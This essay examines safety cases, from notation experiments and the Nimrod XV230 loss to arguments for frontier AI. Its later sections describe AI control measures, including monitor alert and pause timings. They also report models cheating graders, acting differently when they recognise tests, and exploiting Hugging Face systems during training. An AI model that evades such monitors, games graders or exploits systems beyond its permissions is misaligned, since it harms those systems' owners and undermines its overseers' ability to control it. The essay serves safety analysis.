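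Four of the nine participants found the diagrams easy to understand. But the participants rated finding their way around large safety cases, especially graphical ones, as the biggest challenge of using them. Five recommended combining diagrams with text and tables. One safety analyst uses GSN sparingly and explains each diagram in the surrounding text.

A larger interview study also suggests that people use both forms. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners. Seventeen had used structured notations such as GSN, 13 had used narrative reports, and 11 had used both. Holloway had predicted in 2008 that text would eventually become the main form, with diagrams supporting it. Four of the 19 practitioners criticised structured notations, and one complained that extra elements such as "context" and "solutions" distract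 from the premises and the reasoning.

These interviews show what people like, which may differ from what they understand. In 2008, Holloway knew of no experiment that had compared notations for safety arguments, and he thought a good one would be very hard to design. The most useful experiments come from neighbouring fields.

In *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions*, Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues (2012) tested 196 students on how a fictional company runs its projects. The students in Eindhoven and Berlin had training in flow charts, while those in Sydney did not. All of them answered the same six questions before reading about the process, after reading either a text or a set of diagrams, and again after reading the other version. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

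| Group | Read first | Before | After the first version | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven (74 students) | Diagrams | 1.96 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| Eindhoven (55) | Text | 1.78 | 2.73 | 3.16 |
| Berlin (13) | Diagrams | 1.77 | 2.85 | 2.54 |
| Berlin (13) | Text | 1.62 | 2.77 | 2.85 |
| Sydney (19) | Diagrams | 2.05 | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Sydney (22) | Text | 1.86 | 2.68 | 3.55 |

The untrained students in Sydney learned a statistically significant amount from the text but not from the diagrams. This doesn't prove the text was better, because the groups were small and the direct comparison between text and diagrams was not significant. The order seems to have mattered more. Sydney students who read the text first gained a lot from the diagrams afterwards, but those who began with the diagrams gained almost nothing from the text. Even the best group got fewer than four of the six questions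 right.

Tables did best in a test with professionals. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017), in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, asked 61 people to find information about the security risks of an online bank. Some used a table, some used a diagram with icons, and some used the same diagram with written labels instead of icons. With the table, 92% of the items people gave were correct, and they found 92% of the correct items. The figures were 83% and 77% for the labelled diagram, and 68% and 62% for the diagram with icons.

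Five of the experiment's twelve questions used the wrong terms for the diagrams, so Labunets and colleagues discarded those five for everyone. Participants also had to look things up to answer the questions, such as which weaknesses could lead to a particular incident, and tables are good for that.

Other experiments had results more favorable to diagrams. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, compared graphical and textual notes on diagrams of security threats. People understood both equally well but spent 23% less time on each task with the graphical ones. *On the Effect of Using SysML Requirement Diagrams to Comprehend Requirements* (2014) reports two experiments with 87 students, who understood a specification better when it included diagrams as well as text.

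For a newcomer to a safety case, then, it is sensible to explain the argument in words first and then show a small diagram with written labels. This fits the practitioners' advice and needs no new notation, which Hawkins also thinks is unnecessary for better safety cases. But all four experiments tested whether people understood a document's contents. An assessor also has to notice what is missing, and the form that is quickest to read may not be the best for that.

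Readers can also misunderstand a clear statement, such as a number for confidence. Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of putting numbers on confidence. Some worried that people outside the field would trust an unreliable figure because engineers' numbers are usually trustworthy. Another imagined telling a regulator that they were 86% confident a system would not harm anyone, and then having to defend the mathematics instead of the system.

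Some were also unsure whether to leave answered defeaters in the final version, because a reader unfamiliar with the method may see only a list of things wrong with the system. A short note explaining that the developer looked for these problems on purpose would probably help more than deleting them.

### Telling the public about risk in advance

Members of the public have the least access to a safety argument, and they usually can't question the developer. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Safety Argumentation Lifecycle for Automated Vehicles* that developers of self-driving cars should tell people about the residual risk before the cars are on the road. Car engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, while many people may expect no deaths at all. Slogans such as "Vision Zero" encourage that expectation.

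Loba and colleagues think this partly explains why a single accident can harm a developer so severely. They mention that Uber and Cruise both suspended operations after accidents. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, since people might have been just as angry if they had known the risk in advance.

Their proposal is to treat the safety argument, perhaps in GSN, as the "core representation" of how safe the car is. The developer then derives a separate document from it for each group of readers:

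| Document | Reader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Release document | Managers who decide whether to go ahead | Explain the remaining uncertainties and residual risk |
| Safety report | The public | Explain what the car can and can't do, and promote acceptance |
| Conformity case | A certification agency | Show that the car meets particular standards |

For example, before a car moves from the test track to public roads, the team would produce a release document from the current version of the argument. Each document should state the same risk reduction as the argument, and the same basis for it, so that a reader can trace both back. This would make it harder for a developer to tell its managers one thing and the public another.

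The two purposes of the public report can conflict, because an honest account of what the car can't do might make people less willing to accept it. The release document doesn't have to win public acceptance, so it is likely to be franker. It would be useful to compare the two and, if the public report omits a serious uncertainty that the release document includes, ask why.

A summary also has to leave things out. Suppose the maker of Holloway's control system tells the public that it has "eliminated or reduced all identified hazards to an acceptable level". This is a fair summary, but it omits what "acceptable" means and the fact that the list of hazards came from a single analysis. The limit for the third hazard was one in a thousand per year. If 10,000 systems were in use, that limit would allow up to about ten such events a year. Someone who had read only the summary would be shocked by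 the first event, although the engineers had planned for it.

The maker could add the figure of ten events a year in one plain sentence. It is harder to explain how much the figure depends on the fault tree analysis, and what would show the analysis was wrong. Those details help a critic begin to question the figure. A reader of a smooth summary won't know they are missing, whereas a redacted report usually shows where text has been removed.

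Loba and colleagues recognise that deriving one document from another introduces uncertainty, and they leave managing it to future work. They have not yet tested the approach on readers. One test would be to give people the public report, ask how many accidents they expect in the first year, and compare their answers with the developer's estimate.

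## Does writing to persuade distort the writer's judgement?

Some engineers think that writing a safety case makes a developer worse at finding dangers. They usually cite Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe, and she distrusts documents of this kind.

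In her slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she reasons that someone can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, and some evidence for it, even if it isn't. Because of confirmation bias, people also notice and interpret evidence in ways that suit their goals. Engineers who set out to prove that a system is safe will therefore concentrate on the evidence that it is and build their argument from that. She concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of arguments for safety at all.

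This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the ventilator team finds a past patient whom the system would have taken off the machine too early. Someone suspects that the patient's record is wrong, checks it, finds a mistake and removes the record from the test. That is reasonable, but nobody checks the records on which the system did well, and some of those are wrong too. The test results improve, and the team believes them.

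The bias could also spread to the reader. Leveson also worried that regulators who work through a developer's evidence may adopt the developer's way of thinking when they ought to oppose it, according to Andrew Rae's summary in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. If so, independent review would correct less of the bias than people hope. Leveson would therefore have certifiers try to show that the system is unsafe.

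### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review of the wider causes, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the Nimrod's mid-air refuelling, and that a hot-air pipe in a fuselage compartment had ignited it. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no system to put it out. The manufacturers had created the danger in three steps, by fitting the pipe in about 1969, adding to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The investigators relied on photographs and recordings because most of the wreckage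 had disappeared. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case, which involved three organisations, had begun the year before. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

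| Organisation | Its job | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards | Left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" |
| The Ministry's Nimrod project team | Manage the work, then deal with the outstanding hazards | Gave the job to a fairly junior person without enough supervision, and did not read the reports carefully |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Advise independently | Approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

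The two percentages overlap. The fire hazard from the hot-air pipe, number H73 on the list, was both open and unclassified.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the assessment. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open, many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. The project team could have discovered this by reading the reports. QinetiQ was supposed to be the safeguard if the team didn't, but it never clarified its role, sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting and asked no useful questions. The team then had the manufacturer's assurance and the adviser's approval, although the assessment was incomplete, and it went on to classify H73 as "tolerable".

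The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss took no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

### Bias, or nobody reading?

Some of this looks like confirmation bias. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as form-filling. In November 2004, before they had finished it, the same kind of pipe ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

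But the fire hazard was already a numbered entry on the list. BAE did not assess it properly, the project team put it in the wrong category, and QinetiQ did not read about it. Haste, concealment and unread reports would have ruined any assessment, including one that set out to show the aircraft was unsafe. An afternoon's review by a sceptical reader might have helped more than a different kind of document.

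Haddon-Cave blamed the Nimrod accident on old design flaws and years of cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry, as well as on the safety case. *The Nimrod Review* describes a logistics organisation under pressure to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and a team of reviewers who had warned in 1998 about low manning and declining experience. Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Leveson's slides therefore go too far in saying that the investigation placed "primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* is closer to his findings when it calls their use "a major contributor".

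Haddon-Cave (2017) gave the critics some support in a lecture to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security, but he also called them "invaluable" if people use them properly.

We cannot tell from the accident how common such failures are. Inquiries follow disasters, so the public rarely hears about an equally bad safety case for an aircraft that never caught fire, or a good one that revealed a flaw in time.

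### The risk case

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally, which tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. Lord Cullen had heard a similar complaint earlier, when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash about a decade after recommending safety cases for offshore oil. A former railway inspector told him that railway auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

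The Nimrod review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk rather than assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence would stop paying manufacturers and consultants to write them and would produce short ones itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have a single risk case, which the regulator would own and which would be kept up to date for as long as the aircraft flew.

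Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid thought the writer should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and point out any that aren't yet. They also thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case an old aircraft should have had when it was new. Instead, the writer should start from the hazards the aircraft has now and ask what the people operating it need to know to manage them. A team working this way would have treated an open hazard like H73 as an important result rather than an obstacle to finishing the safety case.

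The new name, "risk case", would probably have changed less than the new method. Haddon-Cave proposed defining a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", so its author would still be trying to confirm something favourable. Moving the work into the Ministry would not have been enough either, because the Ministry's own team made the final mistake about H73.

In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs how the government would carry out the recommendations, including by creating a military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The new Military Aviation Authority adopted many of the ideas but not the proposed new name. It still calls for a "compelling" argument that an aircraft is safe, and the Ministry's general guidance, *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases*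 (2024), still has "safety cases" in its title.

The Authority's principles suggest two possible reasons. First, the Authority requires risks to be both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Haddon-Cave's definition mentions only the second requirement, but a risk can meet it and still be too high to accept. Second, the Authority separates those who prepare the argument from those who accept it, which would be awkward if the regulator owned the document.

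It did take up his point about ownership. Each military aircraft in service now has a named officer who is responsible for the risk to life and owns the safety case, and work on the case starts before the Ministry has chosen a design. The Authority refuses to supply a template because people might fill it in without thinking. But the Authority had recognised, even before a study it commissioned reported in 2016, that too many safety cases still stored evidence without connecting it to a claim.

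### Arguing both sides

Kelly called one result of writing to persuade the "apologetic safety case". The writer argues, in effect, that something doesn't quite work as intended but is all right because of something else, which spares the developer an expensive redesign. Kelly also warned that teams often have someone who can build an argument but nobody who can attack it.

The SCSC guidance suggests redefining a safety case so that it sets out, "without bias", both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of the system. It compares this to a trial, where the jury hears both the prosecution and the defence. It rejects arguing only that the system is unsafe, because that would replace one bias with another. It also points out that a safety case can succeed by showing that a system is not yet safe enough, since somebody needs to know that.

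According to the guidance, the two sides can appear in one document or two, but it probably matters who writes them. In court, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer are different people, and only one of them can win. An engineer who hopes for approval and has to write both sides could easily argue thoroughly that the system is safe and only weakly that it isn't. The staged search for defeaters that Barrett and colleagues recommend reduces this problem because its last stage involves outsiders. The outsiders still have to read what they are reviewing, which QinetiQ did not do.

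### Do other kinds of regulation avoid the bias?

Some engineers accept that confirmation bias exists but doubt that safety cases are more prone to it than other approaches. In another message in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a practitioner who had worked on a three-year rail project agreed with Leveson about the bias but called it "a natural human failing" that affects every regulatory framework. He had found the safety case a very clear way to communicate with the rail authority.

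Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked on the same list why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from the bias "in spades" if it is such a big problem. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, argued that assessors read much the same documents under either system, so any psychological effect should be the same in both.

This reply is fair about assessors, but less so about writers. An engineer completing a checklist may be as keen to pass as one writing an argument, but the checklist can force the first engineer to look in places the second would avoid. However, a checklist covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it thought of.

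Leveson prefers to either of these an American defence standard that requires a developer to identify hazards and to eliminate or control them throughout the system's life, but lets the developer choose the methods. She also developed STPA, a technique for finding dangerous interactions between parts that are all working as intended. When analysts applied it to a missile defence system, they found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. She reports that analysts have found many more potential problems with STPA than with fault trees.

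That is a good reason to use STPA. But it is evidence about ways of finding hazards, and a developer could use STPA and then write a safety case about the results. To show that the argument itself does harm, Leveson would need to compare two teams that used the same technique, only one of which had to argue that the system was safe.

### What anyone has measured

In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) describes an experiment on whether notation affects how people structure their arguments. Hobbs says researchers have already shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias. The software company BlackBerry QNX is more cautious. Its paper on notations mentions "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is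 safe.

An experiment that compares notations can help someone choose between diagrams, but it can't show whether safety cases bias people more than other methods do, because every participant writes a safety case. A more useful experiment would give engineers the same file on a system with several planted hazards, ask half to argue that the system is safe and half to report its dangers, and count the hazards each group finds. The result would still apply only to people working alone for a few hours, without a regulator asking questions.

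Evidence about accidents is no better, since other changes could also explain the fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha. Habli and colleagues describe published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They single out a 2017 study by Rinehart and others as the main research on how well safety cases work, but it relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. Many practitioners like safety cases, which might mean that the work helps or only that it feels worthwhile.

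They consider confirmation bias a credible criticism, unlike some others. They also insist that a fair test must count what else the money could have bought. For example, a hospital might spend £100,000 on a safety case for its ventilator system and find two hazards, when the same money would have paid for six months of supervised trials that might have found five.

Nobody has settled this, for practical reasons. Companies seldom publish their safety cases or share data, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice for comparison. Accidents are also rare, so even a large difference between two methods could take decades to show up in the records. Habli and colleagues suggest watching engineers at work and comparing rival explanations of how safety cases affect them, including unflattering ones. For example, if writing the argument helps engineers understand their system better,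 an observer should see them change their minds or their designs as they write, whereas if Leveson is right, the observer should see them explain away bad results.

Leveson is therefore right that there is almost no evidence that safety cases are effective. Habli and colleagues point out that the same is true of most safety activities. This lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases are ineffective.

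### Risk reports for AI

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, brought the objection to AI in 2025. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that AI companies should publish reports that gather the evidence for and against catastrophic risk. Such a report would cover:

- incidents, such as security breaches or cases where a model misbehaved
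- whether the company kept its safety commitments, and how well they worked
- interviews with relevant employees about the risks they see now and expect later
- risks that the company doesn't have enough evidence to rule out.

The company would not have to say how large the risk is, though someone would have to judge which evidence is important. Anthropic has since published reports of this general kind.

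Greenblatt expects that trying to write a safety case would be bad for researchers' thinking, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. He thinks the effect would be worse at an AI company, which very likely wouldn't stop if it couldn't make a good case. The researchers would know in advance that the model was going ahead, and their employer would want the document to make the model look as good as possible. He also doubts that companies will write serious safety cases about the risks that worry him most. People disagree a lot about those risks, and he thinks a collection of evidence would be more useful to them than one side's argument. He doesn't see checking whether a company has followed its own safety policy as a substitute, because he considers the current policies weak and vague.

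He admits that companies could play down the dangers in a risk report too. Ideally, he would have outsiders write it, with the same access as employees but no place in the company's management.

### The burden of proof

Greenblatt himself gives the main counterargument, which is that developers should have to show that their systems are safe and shouldn't go ahead if they can't. A company that only has to report evidence doesn't need a good reason to think its system is safe. Evidence about advanced AI will probably be sparse, and companies can hide bad results or avoid looking for them. A company's failure to argue for safety would sound to the public like a reason to pause, while a thin risk report with no compelling evidence of danger would sound like permission to continue.

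He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but he expects that in practice a demand for safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that complaining about their quality would not be enough to make anyone act. Meanwhile, employees would have less reason to look for signs of danger. He would still like developers to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. They might also include a safety case in the risk report so that others can criticise it.

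The strength of this answer depends on whether anyone can refuse approval. A reactor developer needs approval from a regulator like ONR, so a missing or weak argument has consequences, and no longer demanding one would be a real loss. If nobody can refuse, a company can publish a poor safety case and carry on, and a list of incidents may alarm the public more than the safety case does.

A risk report still needs protection against arguing from ignorance. Greenblatt's requirement that a company list the risks it cannot rule out offers some protection, since a company that had barely looked for a danger would have to admit that it couldn't rule it out. But the company decides which risks it has ruled out, unless independent reviewers can check its claims.

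A reader of the article replied that changing the document's name would make little difference, because researchers who would leave extremely dangerous capabilities out of a safety case would be unlikely to include them in a "risk report". This is probably right about the name, and it applies to Haddon-Cave's risk case as well. The objection is weaker against a required list of contents. A company can leave a security breach out of an argument without anyone noticing, but if it has to report every serious breach, leaving one out breaks a rule.

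Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking, which is nearly the opposite of Greenblatt's prediction. He says that trying to work out a complete safety case led him to consider how to guard against a model that might misbehave too rarely for tests to reveal it but often enough to matter once millions of people use it. Both men could be right if researchers think more clearly when they sketch an argument in private but less clearly when they defend one for an employer.

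Another expert, commenting anonymously, thinks companies should have to argue for safety precisely because they want to release AI that may be unsafe. Buck Shlegeris thinks researchers pay far too much attention to safety cases, because the political will for such costly measures is so unlikely.

Clymer himself prefers risk reports for now, because they take less work and restrict development less. He would also call safety cases "risk assessments" in the United States so that politicians will listen, because people there associate the term "safety case" with slow European regulation. Haddon-Cave also wanted a new name, but his aim was to make the writers think differently.

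## What do frontier AI developers write, and for whom?

Safety cases for AI were a very new practice when Greenblatt and Clymer gave their different views of them. In 2024, researchers began to work out in detail what a safety case would look like for "frontier" models, which are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day.

Clymer and three colleagues made the most influential early attempt that year, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They sorted the possible arguments into four types:

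- Inability: the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, or if a user asked it to.
- Control: the model might be able to, but monitoring, restricted access and similar measures would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

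They expected developers to move roughly down this list as models improved, because an argument from inability stops working once the model is able.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps. The developer writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. Someone else, perhaps an outside auditor, reviews it. It then goes to whoever makes the decision. If the company regulates itself, that could be its board of directors. Under government regulation, it would be the regulator, who might also do the reviewing.

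Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a company policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. A board that approved the framework may be satisfied with a safety case showing that staff followed it, but a regulator has no reason to assume that the framework is any good. Buhl and colleagues think the safety case must defend the framework too, for example by explaining why a model below the company's capability thresholds is safe enough to release. Without that explanation, a company could follow its framework and still release a dangerous model.

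### An argument from inability

Inability is the simplest of the four arguments, and for a while developers' frameworks implicitly relied on it. In November 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the government's science department, published a worked version of it for cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it down into the ways the model could contribute to serious harm ("risk models"), the tasks it would have to manage for each of these ("proxy tasks"), the test conditions, and the results.

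Filled in for an imaginary model, one branch of the argument might run:

- Claim: the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk when the public uses it through the company's website.
- Risk model: a criminal with little technical skill uses it to attack a company that he couldn't have attacked alone.
- Proxy task: to help him much, the model would have to be able to break into a small practice network with weak defences.
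- Conditions: testers switch off the model's safeguards, give it suitable tools and let it try 50 times.
- Result: it never succeeds.

Other branches would cover skilled attackers and a model acting on its own.

The reasoning has a simple logical form. Let H stand for "the model could do serious harm" and T for "the model could do the task". Then the argument is:

H ⇒ T, and ¬T, therefore ¬H

The step is valid, so a critic has to attack a premise. "¬T" is false if the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, in which case a user with better prompts might succeed. "H ⇒ T" is false if the model could do harm in a way that doesn't involve the task.

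A developer using this form of argument also needs a fairly easy task that the model can't do. If a model can't get into a weakly defended network, it almost certainly can't get into a strongly defended one. Failing a very hard task is much weaker evidence of inability, because the model might still harm all the organisations with worse defences.

Someone also has to say how much risk is unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument in which the limit is a chance of one in ten million per year that the system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. They offer this limit only as an illustration, but a developer could not show that a system meets it just by running the system and seeing no such event. After n independent years without one, one could be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below about 3/n. To get below one in ten million, the developer would need about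 30 million uneventful years.

The developer must therefore rely on experts to judge which capabilities would enable such an event. The sketch calls these capabilities "red lines" and lists the expert consultation as part of the evidence. The sketch also includes a safety margin, because people find better ways to use a model after release. The margin covers a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, along with some further training. Once improvements have used up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

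### Why the argument has run out

Nobody can now find a suitable task that the strongest models fail. The security company Irregular found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% in simulated attacks on networks. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 94%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* does report one limit, that the model's successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets". A developer might have based a narrower inability argument on that limit.

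AISI's results of 1 December 2026 make even this hard to defend. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) says this one has "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The table gives the results that Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

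| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. So the results don't prove that these models could breach a well-guarded real company's network, and they may not contradict Irregular's finding. But the developer has to show that the model *can't* do serious harm, and if the model succeeds at the hardest available task, the developer has almost no evidence for that claim.

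AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, and it says the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. This is the right way to test an inability argument, because that argument is about what the model can do. The results do not settle whether an argument that relies on safeguards holds.

OpenAI began to give up the claim of inability before AISI published. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level. The developer bears the burden of proof, so this is enough to defeat an inability argument. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model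 in November, and AISI considers its own results to support this rating for both Astra models.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the task is so hard that these failures are not very reassuring. OpenAI rates the model "High", one level below Critical, and does not release High models without safeguards either.

OpenAI now has to use arguments from further down Clymer's list. For GPT-6 Astra, it relies on monitoring everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and on an alignment evaluation that the model must pass before staff can use it. Monitoring supports an argument from control, and the evaluation supports one from trustworthiness. OpenAI also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

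These arguments have more parts that can fail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

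A model might therefore continue for about an hour after the monitors first detect something. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an hour looks short enough to interrupt a similar attack. But the median time fell by almost two-thirds from one Astra model to the next, and a model could do some damage long before it finished. The argument also assumes that the monitors notice the activity. A reviewer would want to know how often they catch a capable model that is trying to hide its actions.

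Developers who let people download their models have a harder time arguing that the models are safe, because they can't monitor a copy on somebody else's computer and its owner can remove the safeguards. Unless they can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm in question, they have little basis for a safety case.

### Is it enough to test the finished model?

Some safety engineers think this approach starts too late. In other industries, Feakins and colleagues point out, a safety case covers a system from early design until it goes out of service. Most safety cases AI researchers have proposed instead justify releasing a model that already exists. The developer tests the model, finds nothing unacceptable and concludes that it is safe to deploy.

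They compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of many engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The equivalent for AI might be to change the training so that a model never learns much about biological weapons, or to ask, before building a new kind of model, whether its reasoning will be harder to monitor. A developer who writes the safety case at the end has missed the chance to make these decisions differently, as happened at Sellafield.

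They also object that AI researchers sometimes leave out the argument. In AISI's cyber template, evidence is linked directly to the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no explanation of why the evidence is enough. This matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, whose failures on Zero Energy are some evidence that it can't carry out a new kind of attack. A developer who had to write down the reasoning would need to explain why failing on one very secure network means that the model couldn't succeed on a less secure one, and would probably notice that the first doesn't imply the second.

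Feakins and colleagues' third complaint is that work by Hilton and others, as they read it, implies that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the opposite may be true, because the harder a system is to understand, the more its safety depends on the people running it. They think Greenblatt's objection applies to this narrow kind of safety case, since engineers are supposed to gather evidence about risks throughout development anyway.

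The AI researchers have a partial answer. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example but say safety cases could also inform other decisions, such as whether to begin a training run. Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training a model. Both papers were also early attempts to develop a method that did not yet exist.

The comparison with aircraft assumes a kind of knowledge that AI developers lack. An aircraft engineer can explain why a thicker fan blade survives a bird strike. AI developers choose the data and the training method, but they often can't predict what the model will be able to do or how it will behave. If nobody knows what effect those decisions had, a record of making them carefully is weak evidence of safety, and testing the finished model may be the best evidence available.

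This is a good reason to give tests more weight than an aircraft engineer would, but it doesn't justify waiting until the end to run them. Developers can also test a model during training, and by 2026 they had a strong reason to do so, because a model could cause harm before release, and a safety argument about release doesn't cover that period. That summer, OpenAI models exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that the models were behaving as intended.

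### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) applies safety cases at an earlier stage, during training. It argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards it for doing well. The model may learn to cheat the grader, and it may have access to tools and computer networks while it learns.

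According to the Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the document should cover three technical matters:

- Alignment: the team checks the training data and graders for flaws that would reward bad behaviour, and tracks whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test.
- Containment: the team isolates the environments in which the model runs, attacks them to find weaknesses, and keeps tamper-proof records of what the model did.
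- Monitoring: if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by the deadline, the training run pauses automatically.

Someone who did not write the safety case then looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and sets out both in a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that relies on the case.

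This answers much of the criticism from Feakins and colleagues. The argument comes before training rather than after, it covers how the company works as well as how the model performs, and new information can reopen it. The dissent report also separates the person who attacks the case from those who defend it, as the SCSC guidance recommends in its comparison with a trial.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that the senior managers in charge of a run, such as the head of research, should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. One weakness is that the head of research may therefore be judging a run that he or she is responsible for. This matters less because any one of the other leaders can still stop the run.

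The dissent report also depends on employees feeling free to criticise their colleagues' work. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. The company defends the dismissals by alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

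OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and does not claim that it can write real ones yet. It doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Experience with one model is therefore a poor guide to the next, whereas a reactor designer can draw on decades of operating similar plants.

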